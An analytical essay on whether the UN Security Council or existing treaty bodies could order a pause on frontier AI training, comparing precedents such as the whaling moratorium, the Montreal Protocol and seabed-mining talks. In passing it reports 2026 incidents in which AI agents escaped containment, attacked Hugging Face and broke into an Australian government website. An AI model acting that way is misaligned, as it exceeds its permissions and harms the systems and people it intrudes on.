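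Neither India nor Pakistan has tested a nuclear weapon since the resolution. But India had already declared a moratorium in May, and Pakistan announced its own within a week of the vote, so the resolution was at most part of the reason. Both countries kept building warheads and missiles, and they had less need of further tests after those they carried out in May. An AI developer might similarly offer to pause one conspicuous training run while continuing its research.

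### Rules for every state

An order to a single state would leave companies free to train models in other countries. A rule binding all states would close that gap, and the Council has made several such rules, the two best known in 2001 and 2004.

On 28 September 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373. The resolution requires all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. It names no country and has no end date. Much of its content came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified, so the Council in effect imposed parts of the treaty on states that had not joined it.

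Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, requires every state to control materials and technology related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain such weapons. It followed months of negotiation and an open debate in which many governments complained that the Council was acting as a legislature. India objected that the Council was taking on law-making powers the Charter does not give it. Pakistan, then an elected member, said the Council could not legislate for the world, but voted for the resolution after the sponsors made changes.

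The complaint has a respectable legal basis. Articles 39 to 41 seem written for particular crises, and states normally accept general rules by joining treaties. Even the judges in Tadić's case observed that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense. The Council is also badly suited to making general rules, since any of its five permanent members can veto a rule it doesn't want to obey.

On the other hand, Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to come from one country. Practice has supported this reading. Nearly all states have reported to the Council on how they apply resolution 1540, and in 2022 the Council extended the mandate of the committee that oversees it until 2032. It is now hard to argue that general rules always exceed the Council's powers.

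Still, both resolutions targeted conduct that no government openly defended. Frontier developers are lawful companies whose governments want them to succeed. A general ban on large training runs would burden states that host such companies or hope to, and many more of them would ask why 15 governments should decide.

Resolution 1540 may already cover a small part of AI. It requires states to control technology that is on their own export control lists and could help someone design a biological weapon. If a state listed a pathogen-design model, it would have to control that model. This duty could restrict who gets the model or its design, but it would not require anyone to stop training.

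### The climate draft of 2021

Supporters of a Council role on AI sometimes compare it with climate change, which also arises from ordinary economic activity. On 13 December 2021 the Council voted on a draft resolution from Ireland and Niger that 113 states had co-sponsored. The draft would have asked the Secretary-General to build climate risks into the UN's conflict-prevention work and report on them within two years, but it did not order any cuts in emissions.

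Twelve members voted in favour, India voted against, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the draft. The Russian ambassador said it would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one and distract the Council from the real causes of conflicts. India argued that climate policy belonged in the UN climate convention, where all states take part and rich countries have particular duties.

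The veto did not change the law, because the failure of a draft does not establish that climate change cannot threaten the peace. But the veto blocked even a request for a report, and an order to stop a profitable activity would also fail if a permanent member opposed it. India's argument about the forum is weaker for AI, because no AI treaty has nearly universal membership. Opponents of Council action can instead cite the General Assembly's scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI, though neither can adopt rules.

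### The Council's meetings on AI

Britain convened the first formal Council meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. The United States, under the Biden administration, organized the second in December 2024, and South Korea held a high-level debate in September 2025. Members also met informally. In October 2024 the Council agreed on a presidential statement, drafted by Switzerland, that committed it to consider scientific advances more systematically. Such statements need the consent of all 15 members. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that some members wanted the Council to keep up with the technology so that it could anticipate threats, while others preferred the General Assembly and specialized forums. Russia in particular worried about pre-empting talks under way elsewhere.

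At the 2025 debate, the president of Poland said the Council could lead on rules for AI in armed conflict. The American representative rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. On 31 December four members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement promising to keep following what AI means for the Council's responsibility for peace. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, noted that the four took no position on AI governance because UN members disagreed about whether the Council should have a role in it.

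France, which held the presidency, went further and made frontier AI itself the subject of a meeting on 23 September 2026. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired, and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke as invited experts. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that this was the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

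France gave two reasons for involving the Council. In an essay that Puel (2026) posted as *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, Barrot cited that summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had acted outside their developers' limits. He called Hugging Face a Franco-American platform, which makes the July attack look less like a domestic American affair. He also suspected that governments had not heard of every incident. The other reason, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), was that AI gives more people expertise they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The Council already deals with the spread of such weapons, so this reason is the safer basis for involving it.

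France was not asking for a pause. In late August, Barrot had said he did not aim to curb innovation or slow progress, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). He wanted developers to evaluate models before release and monitor them afterwards, and governments to share information about serious incidents.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded for the United States. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports him as saying that the speed of AI was "not a reason to pause its further development", and that dialogue in the Council must not drift towards global governance. He said each country should legislate for its own people. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying that bodies like the Council should share best practices to build domestic capacity.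 Kratsios did not argue that Article 39 excludes AI, but the United States has a veto, so its policy is more of an obstacle than a legal objection would be.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He spent much of his speech on American dominance, accusing unnamed powers of trying to keep their lead through monopoly, and invited countries to join China's AI governance initiative. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Accepting Council orders to its own laboratories would go much further, however, and Fu's complaints about monopoly suggest that he would scrutinize any pause that froze the American lead.

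FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* reports that, among the other members, Greece wanted the Council to examine AI's consequences for peace without replacing the bodies that make technical rules. Latvia proposed an informal group of experts, and Pakistan warned that a slowdown must not become a new way of controlling access.

Latvia returned to the subject during its presidency, holding an open debate on 24 November about technology and conflict resolution. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of verifying risks, but named the Assembly's panel and dialogue as the way to reach them. According to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026), India told the Council that the use of new technologies in conflicts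 must respect sovereignty, and warned that terrorists could misuse them.

As far as press reports show, the Council had adopted no resolution devoted to AI by early December 2026, and no member had circulated a draft for a training pause.

### Whether frontier training threatens the peace

A government that wanted the Council to order a pause would have to persuade it of four things.

It is well established that a danger can threaten the peace before anyone uses force. In 1992 the Council's members declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could threaten international peace. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, although nobody had caused it deliberately, and asked states to send help and lift travel restrictions. The order to Iran also dealt with a future risk. Fitzmaurice's warning still matters, because "threat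 to the peace" is so elastic a term that it gives the Council little guidance about where to stop. That is a reason for the Council to be careful about finding that AI threatens the peace, but it does not rule out such a finding.

*Frontier AI is now such a danger.* Bengio told the Council that AI agents had escaped containment and done things that would be crimes if a person did them. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. This is much better evidence of a cross-border effect than the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim was a foreign government. But the intrusion was modest, and it brought Australia and the United States, which are close allies, nowhere near a conflict. A European diplomat told Reuters that algorithms could set off a war by interacting with each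 other, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. That would be graver, but no one has seen it happen.

dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, whose company was the victim in July, cautioned the Council against "fear-based narratives" and said that AI had also helped his staff defend themselves. His point bears more on the size of the danger than on whether it exists, and Article 39 sets no standard of proof. The Council could reasonably find that AI agents which attack other countries' systems threaten the peace. To find that frontier AI as a whole does so, it would need more evidence than the incidents of 2026.

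The weakest premise in the argument for a pause is that the danger arises from training. The incidents that Barrot cited took place during tests, and a terrorist would need a model that someone had already trained. Supporters of a pause reply that nobody can steal or lose control of a model that does not exist, and that developers learn what a model can do only after training it. This is a fair reason to worry about the next generation of models, but secure testing alone would probably have prevented the incidents Barrot cited.

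*A pause is a suitable measure.* This is the easiest step legally, because Article 40 lets the Council choose whatever provisional measures it considers "necessary or desirable", so it need not prove that nothing milder would work. It is harder politically, because the experts present proposed milder measures. Bengio asked for licences for the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman for common standards and incident reports. Amodei suggested narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and shared systems for evaluating models. If the Council were ready to act, it would probably begin with one of these.

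The argument supports a Council finding about escaped agents, and perhaps an order that governments make developers contain them, but it gives much less support to an order that everyone stop training.

### An order that could pass

The Security Council can lawfully order a pause, but any permanent member, including the United States and China, can veto it. If those two did not consent to limits on themselves, the Council could act only against other countries. An order to a data centre in the Gulf, for example, might be valid but would not affect most frontier training. It would also justify Pakistan's complaint about access.

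The more plausible route is for Washington and Beijing to agree on a pause first and then take it to the Council. The two governments already have a narrow arrangement on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation, but an exchange of warnings is far easier to accept than a halt. If they did agree on a pause, each would worry that companies might move their training runs to other countries. A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could bind all UN members within days, whereas a treaty might take years to collect ratifications. Countries outside the deal would object that two rivals had legislated for everyone else. Their case would be stronger than India's in 2004 because the rule would restrict their lawful industries, but the resolution would still bind them.

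Even then, a government would need domestic law to carry out the order, because Article 25 binds states, not companies. In the United States, the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president enforce Article 41 measures by restricting trade and communications with foreign countries. The act does not clearly cover a training run by an American company in the United States, so a president whose government had voted for the pause might still have to ask Congress for the power to impose it.

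## Pauses adopted under existing treaties

The Security Council can bind a state that opposed its order because every UN member agreed to this when it joined. Governments have made similar agreements, on a smaller scale, in treaties about particular activities such as whaling or making chemicals. Under these treaties, a meeting of the parties can halt or restrict the activity without negotiating a new treaty.

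The treaty determines whether the halt binds a party that voted against it. Some treaties bind all parties once a large enough majority has voted in favor. Others let a party opt out of a majority decision by objecting within a fixed time, or require each government to accept the change separately. If the treaty gives the meeting no power to make rules, the halt is only a recommendation. Many meetings decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no party formally objects.

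### Whaling

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946, set up the International Whaling Commission, in which each party has one vote. An annex called the Schedule contains the detailed rules and is legally part of the treaty. Article V lets the Commission amend the Schedule with three quarters of the votes cast, for example to protect a species, close a season or set a maximum catch.

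On 23 July 1982 the commission used this power to set the catch limit for commercial whaling at zero for all stocks from the 1985/86 season. The proposal needed 24 votes and passed by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions. Many of the 25 countries in favour had no whaling industry, and several had joined only a few years earlier. Whaling countries resented this, but the treaty is open to any state.

The opponents had a serious argument that the decision exceeded the commission's powers under Article V, which requires amendments to rest on scientific findings and to consider the interests of the whaling industry. The commission's scientists had not recommended a halt for every stock, and some stocks were fairly large. Supporters replied that the population estimates were too uncertain to rely on and that earlier quotas had let one species after another collapse. The power to set a maximum catch plausibly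 includes the power to set it at zero, but no court has ruled on whether the 1982 decision met Article V's other conditions.

Dissatisfied states had little need to go to court because Article V also lets a government exempt itself from an amendment by objecting within 90 days. An objection gives other governments more time to object. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had also voted against it but did not object, so it bound them.

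Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan agreed to withdraw its own after the United States threatened to cut Japan's fishing quota in American waters. Norway kept its objection and has hunted minke whales commercially since 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, which put it in roughly the same position as if it had objected in time.

Japan could still catch whales under Article VIII, which lets a government issue permits to kill them "for purposes of scientific research", and it issued permits for hundreds of whales a year in the Antarctic. Australia sued, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to four, that Japan's programme did not fit the exception and therefore breached the zero catch limit. The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated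 aims, without trying to define science. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005 and produced two peer-reviewed papers, and Japan had hardly considered using non-lethal methods instead.

An AI pause with an exception for safety research would invite the same dispute, since a developer could describe almost any large training run as research. The whaling judgment offers a workable test for such claims, but Australia could bring that case only because both it and Japan had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

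The court also held that the commission's many resolutions criticizing Japan's permits did not count as an agreed interpretation of the treaty where they had been adopted without Japan's support. It found, however, that Japan had a duty to cooperate with the commission and to give its recommendations due regard. Lauterpacht had proposed a similar duty for recommendations of the General Assembly.

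In September 2018 Japan proposed a way to resume commercial whaling, and the commission rejected it by 41 votes to 27. Japan announced its withdrawal in December, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. It limited the hunt to its own waters and gave up whaling in the Antarctic.

In the early 1980s, commercial fleets killed more than 10,000 whales a year. The total has recently been below 2,000, though falling demand for whale products also contributed to the decline. The 1982 decision called for a review of its effects by 1990, but the catch limit is still zero because changing it requires three quarters of the votes. Governments asked to accept a "temporary" halt to AI training would have reason to check whether it expires automatically or ends only when a majority agrees.

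### Ocean fertilisation

In 2007 an American company, Planktos, planned to spread iron over a patch of the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands and sell credits for the carbon it expected to remove. Phytoplankton, which are microscopic marine plants, absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, and in parts of the ocean a shortage of iron limits their growth. Two treaties restrict dumping at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the 1996 Protocol that is meant to replace it eventually, and their parties had to decide whether either one applied.

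Both treaties define dumping as the deliberate disposal of waste or other matter. They exclude placing matter in the sea for a purpose other than mere disposal, provided this is not contrary to the treaty's aims. A company that adds iron to the sea to make algae grow could therefore argue that it is not dumping.

On 31 October 2008 the parties to both treaties adopted resolution LC-LP.1 by consensus. They agreed that the treaties covered ocean fertilisation. They also agreed that, given the state of knowledge at the time, fertilisation other than legitimate scientific research "should not be allowed", and that governments should regard it as contrary to the treaties' aims. Commercial projects could therefore no longer rely on the exclusion. Research could go ahead if a government had assessed the particular experiment.

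The resolution is not legally binding, and the word "should" reflects that. It still carries more weight than an ordinary appeal because it records how the parties understand a term in a binding treaty. A government that let a company fertilise the ocean for profit would have to explain why this was not unlawful dumping, despite having joined a consensus that it was.

The resolution did not prevent every breach. In 2012 a company backed by a Haida village in British Columbia spread about 100 tonnes of an iron compound in the Pacific, mainly to increase salmon stocks. Canada, a party to the Protocol, investigated only after the iron had been released. No commercial industry has developed since, partly because of the moratorium and partly because experiments had cast doubt on how much carbon the method stores.

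In October 2013 the Protocol's parties adopted an amendment that would turn the restriction into a legal duty. Its new Article 6*bis* forbids listed kinds of marine geoengineering unless the list allows a permit. Ocean fertilisation is the only activity on the list, and only research can get a permit. But an amendment to the Protocol takes effect only when two thirds of the parties have accepted it, and then only for those that have. By 2025 about half a dozen of more than 50 parties had accepted this one, so it is still far from entering into force.

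Adding to the list would be much easier, because changes to the Protocol's annexes bind every party that doesn't opt out within 100 days. The parties have identified four other techniques they might list, including spraying sea salt to brighten clouds. In a 2023 statement, they said that activities other than legitimate research on these techniques should be deferred.

An international body could use the 2008 method for AI only if it had a treaty whose wording could plausibly cover training. The nearest candidate is the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose Conference of the Parties may recommend interpretations. However, the convention expressly excludes most research and development, while the London treaties left the status of fertilisation open. Parties that wanted the convention to cover ordinary training runs would need to amend it.

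### Geoengineering

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every state except the United States has joined, adopted a pause that is broader in subject matter than those under the London treaties but has less legal force. At their October 2010 conference in Nagoya, they adopted decision X/33 on biodiversity and climate change. In paragraph 8(w), they ask governments to ensure that "no climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place" until there is an adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks. The paragraph exempts small experiments in a controlled setting.

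The subject was within the convention's scope. Article 4 covers activities under a state's jurisdiction or control, wherever their effects occur, and Article 14 deals with projects likely to harm biodiversity. The parties have never agreed on a voting rule for substantive matters, so they decide them by consensus, and no party needed an opt-out.

Campaigners such as the ETC Group call paragraph 8(w) a moratorium, and its wording supports them, since it asks governments to stop an activity until certain conditions are met. Many lawyers reply that it is not legally binding, and they are right. Paragraph 8 opens by inviting governments to "consider" the guidance that follows, according to their national circumstances and priorities, and the convention gives its conference no general power to impose new duties. But the word moratorium does not by itself imply a legal duty. The General Assembly's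 requests for a moratorium on the death penalty are also only recommendations.

A non-binding text can still give a government a reason to act at home. In April 2022 Luke Iseman, an American who founded the start-up Make Sunsets later that year, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, hoping to reflect a little sunlight. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit such experiments, citing the convention's moratorium. The conference has reaffirmed paragraph 8(w) more than once.

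Geoengineering was easier to pause than AI would be. In 2010 almost nobody was doing it on a large scale, so governments could ask for a halt without closing an industry. Paragraph 8(w) does not specify who decides when the scientific basis is adequate, and a pause on AI training "until it is safe" would also leave open who decides when that condition is met.

### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how a treaty can bind a party to stricter limits without its separate consent. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its original terms required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

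Article 2(9) allows the parties to adjust those limits on the basis of scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries that get extra time under the treaty and a majority of the other parties. The decision is "binding on all Parties", with no opt-out, and takes effect six months after the UN notifies them.

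In 1990 the parties used Article 2(9) to replace the required halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. They have reached all such decisions by consensus. The power to vote if consensus failed probably helped, since a government that held out could be outvoted and lose its chance to shape the terms.

Adjustment can tighten limits only on chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To limit hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, the parties had to adopt a formal amendment at Kigali in 2016. The amendment binds only states that ratify it, as the United States did in 2022. A party that rejects an adjustment can leave the treaty with a year's notice, though none has. A state that left could no longer trade the controlled chemicals with members.

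A binding adjustment does not necessarily change national law. The American Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the phase-out if the Montreal Protocol's timetable becomes stricter. But in 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce the parties' later decisions on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, treating them as international commitments that American judges could not apply as law.

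A clause like Article 2(9) could let a treaty's parties quickly lower a limit on training runs, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as evidence changed, but only if the treaty already set one. The ozone treaty also worked under favourable conditions. Chemical companies had found substitutes for most uses of CFCs, a fund paid poorer countries to switch, and the United States wanted controls. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute that gives a government the same economic and military advantages.

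### Seabed mining

The UN General Assembly called for a halt to deep-sea mining in 1969, before any treaty covered the subject. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, with a 1994 agreement that revised its mining rules, gave the International Seabed Authority control over minerals on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Since 2023 the Authority's members have argued about whether its Assembly, where every member has a seat, should consider a policy that might lead to a pause.

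*Which organ could adopt a pause*

Article 160 of the convention lets the Assembly set general policies on any matter within the Authority's competence. Article 162 lets the elected 36-member Council set specific policies in line with those general policies. On their own, these articles would allow the Assembly to adopt a pause as a general policy and require the Council to follow it.

The 1994 agreement makes this much harder. The Assembly must set general policies "in collaboration with the Council", and on any matter for which the Council is also competent, it must base its decision on the Council's recommendation. If it disagrees, it can only send the matter back to the Council. The Council is plainly competent on mining applications and environmental rules, so the Assembly can debate and propose a pause but probably cannot impose one alone.

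If efforts at consensus fail, the Assembly decides questions of substance by two thirds of those voting. The Council also needs two thirds for most such questions, and a majority in any one of its interest groups, such as the big investors in mining or the main consumers of the metals, can block the decision. Neither organ's rules allow an individual member to opt out.

Two of the Council's powers come close to a pause. It can issue an emergency order suspending an operation to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, and it can refuse to open areas where substantial evidence shows a risk of such harm. The Council needs evidence about a particular operation or place to use these powers, so they resemble a halt to one dangerous AI training run more than a general moratorium.

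*Four years of argument about an agenda item*

In July 2023 Chile, Costa Rica, France, Palau and Vanuatu proposed an agenda item on a general policy for conserving the marine environment. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), a service that covers environmental talks, reported that China, Nauru and Mexico opposed it. The dispute held up the whole agenda until the last day. The Assembly's president warned that members could not adopt any of the session's work without an agenda, according to another Bulletin report (2023).

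Mongabay's *Deep sea mining meetings conclude after stalemate on key agenda items* (2023) quoted Palau's delegate, speaking for the sponsors, as saying that the Assembly "is not a passive organ of the authority". PINA (2023) reported that China then agreed to allow the item in 2024, and that Costa Rica's representative complained that one country could "kidnap the assembly". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, disputed that account, attributing the outcome to procedural rules and saying that South Korea and Norway had also opposed the talks.

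The 2024 debate was about a draft that asked only for a dialogue towards a general policy. China, Saudi Arabia, the African Group and others found the draft unclear and argued that the Council should decide, so Chile withdrew it. Chile tried again in July 2025, relying on the convention's duty to protect the marine environment. Opponents of mining saw the policy as a first step towards a moratorium, according to SpaceWar (2025).

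The African Group again warned against undermining the Council, and China said existing law had no gap in environmental protection, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 25 July 2025* (2025). Members could not agree to proceed. During the same session, several delegations cautioned against "indefinite blanket measures" that might limit the rights of developing states, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Statement by the President on the work of the Assembly* (2025).

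By July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause, up from 12 in 2022. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) does not list Chile's general policy among the Assembly's items that month. Vanuatu had instead proposed a narrower item on gaps in scientific knowledge and how members could judge whether the evidence was sufficient. Vanuatu's item did not win consensus either, but members agreed to continue work on it before the 2027 session, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 31 July 2026* (2026).

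Delegates were free to discuss a pause, and many called for one during the 2026 debate on the Secretary-General's annual report. Palau's president defended it at length. The blocked agenda items, by contrast, would have started a process that could end in a decision. Opponents of an AI pause might likewise tolerate speeches in a general debate and focus on keeping the subject off the agenda for decisions.

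Forcing a vote would not have helped the sponsors much. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 85 of about 172 member states at the 2026 Assembly. The convention requires a majority of members for a quorum, so a contested vote might not have been possible. If 87 states had attended and voted, a decision on substance would have needed 58 votes, well above 46.

*Whether a pause has a basis in the treaty*

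Nauru (now listed in the Authority's records as Naoero), which sponsors a mining contractor, argued in 2026 that neither the convention nor the 1994 agreement provides a basis for a moratorium, and that precaution does not justify an indefinite ban. The argument is strong against a permanent ban, because the members created the Authority partly to organize mining. It is weaker against a pause until adequate rules exist, because Article 145 requires the Authority to ensure effective protection of the marine environment, and the members may reasonably conclude that they don't yet know how to do that.

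In practice a partial pause already exists. The Authority has rules for exploring the seabed but none for commercial mining, and the Council has to adopt them by consensus, so any of its members can delay them. In 2021, however, Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish the rules. The deadline passed in July 2023, and the Council must now consider an application even if the rules are unfinished. In July 2026 delegates were still preparing for the first application.

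Seabed mining differs from AI mainly in what happens when states disagree. Under the convention, a company needs the Authority's approval to mine the international seabed, so disagreement among members tends to keep mining from starting. A developer needs no international approval to train a model, so the same disagreement would let training continue.

The United States has never joined the convention. An American company, The Metals Company USA, has applied to mine the international seabed under the 1980 US law. American delegates told the Assembly in 2026 that the convention's mining rules bind only its parties and that non-parties still have the freedom of the high seas. They also said Washington had not yet approved any application. France and many other members consider mining outside the Authority unlawful. The Assembly discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a special court for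 the convention's mining rules, about the legal consequences, but could not agree on the request.

### Autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its parties add new subjects through protocols, which are separate agreements attached to the main treaty. In 1995 they adopted one banning blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war, so they can act early if they all want to.

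The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to decide at their review conference of 16 to 21 November 2026 whether to open negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed such negotiations. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", Hürriyet Daily News reported.

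Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, and that the final talks ran past four in the morning. The talks ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without settling whether it would be legally binding.

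The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a "concrete result" that would help determine which weapons to ban and which to regulate. Beatrice Fihn, of the advocacy group Lex International, said it meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years", as quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Fihn has the stronger case if success means a binding rule. At an earlier review conference, the parties had also sent the subject back to experts after opposition from Russia, the United States and others, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Some delegations complained even then that a few countries were misusing the consensus rule.

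States were divided in the same way in New York and Geneva, but they adopted a resolution in New York and agreed only to further talks in Geneva. Much of the difference is due to the voting rules. The five states that opposed negotiations in New York in October were outvoted. Four of them, all but North Korea, are parties to the weapons convention, and any one of those four could block a decision in Geneva. A majority rule in Geneva would have let negotiations start, but it would not have bound the objectors, because a protocol applies only to states that consent to it.

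Governments can get around a deadlock by changing forum. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. In 1997, supporters of a landmine ban negotiated their own treaty outside the weapons convention. That treaty has more than 160 parties and has greatly reduced the use of mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined.

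The landmine ban is a hopeful example for a ban on some autonomous weapons, because states that join can give up the weapons even if the great powers do not. A training pause without the great powers would achieve much less, because most frontier training could continue if neither the United States nor China took part, however many other states joined.

### What an AI pause would need to share

| Case | Power and vote | Way out for dissenters | Result | What an AI pause would need for the analogy to hold |
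|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling, 1982 | Article V; three quarters of votes cast | Timely objection, or withdrawal | Catches fell sharply; Norway, Iceland and Japan later resumed commercial whaling | A treaty power to cap training, a tightly drawn research exception, and pressure on states that object |
| Ocean fertilisation, 2008 and 2013 | Agreed reading of "dumping", by consensus; later an amendment | The resolution is not binding; the amendment would bind only states that accept it | At least one breach, no commercial industry, amendment not in force | An existing treaty whose words can cover training, and little money at stake |
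| Geoengineering, 2010 | Paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33; consensus | None needed, because it is guidance | Governments cite it, but it creates no new duty | Wide agreement before the activity becomes an industry |
| Ozone, from 1990 | Article 2(9); consensus, or two thirds with majorities in both groups of countries | Withdrawal from the treaty | A much faster end to CFCs | A limit on training already in force, leading AI states as parties, and acceptable substitutes |
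| Seabed mining, 2023–2026 | General policy by the Assembly with the Council; two thirds if consensus fails | No opt-out for members; the United States stays outside | No formal pause, but no rules for commercial mining either | A rule that nobody may train above a threshold without international approval |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | New protocol; consensus | Any party can block it, and a protocol binds only states that consent | Talks continue until 2028 | Consent from the leading AI states, since any one of them could block the decision |

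## What an AI treaty would need to make a pause binding

The whaling and ozone treaties gave their parties the power to tighten limits. No treaty in force limits AI training in this way, so states that wanted a body able to order a pause would have to negotiate a new treaty. They would have to define the activity it covers, set a threshold, and give someone the power to change that threshold. They would also have to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it, and the rules for inspections and voting.

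Researchers have proposed several designs for such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) provides a full treaty text with commentary. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but admit that there is not yet the political will for their treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a treaty under which states would pause any model that official testers considered too dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes a cap on training as given and examines when states should relax it and how they should be able to leave the agreement.

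### The activity and the threshold

The 2023 open letter left unclear whether further training of an existing model would count. Scher and colleagues settle this by defining a training run as any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters, so later rounds of training count as well as the first large one. Their draft sets these limits, in operations:

- **Above 10<sup>24</sup>:** no party may conduct or permit a new training run.
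- **From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>:** a run needs approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor it.
- **Below 10<sup>22</sup>:** a developer needs no permission.
- **Models that predate the treaty:** no party may permit further training above 10<sup>23</sup>.

A run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. The cap of 10<sup>24</sup> is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. Some well-known models have already exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

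The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ by a factor of 10,000 on how much training compute should trigger regulation. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10<sup>23</sup>, Robert Trager and colleagues 10<sup>24</sup>, and the campaign group PauseAI 10<sup>25</sup>. Some of these thresholds only trigger oversight. Bilge's proposal would let a joint international laboratory train models above 10<sup>23</sup> but ban all training above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The spread is unsurprising because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

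Any fixed cap would also become less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations four years from now could match one that takes about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today (3<sup>4</sup> times as many).

Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes training more efficient or models more capable, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. This is a much bigger concession than a cap on computation, because it restricts what scientists may work on and share. Finke assumes only a cap and accepts that AI would keep improving under it.

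Without a research ban, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap. Miotti and Wasil propose that they review it at least once a year in Geneva. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study such thresholds, think it may need revising every couple of months. Ordinary amendments are far too slow for this, as the 2013 amendment on ocean fertilisation shows. States would have to let a body change the cap without seeking their consent each time.

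### Who could order a pause

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the treaty by consensus and could later admit other members. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Its director-general could change the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

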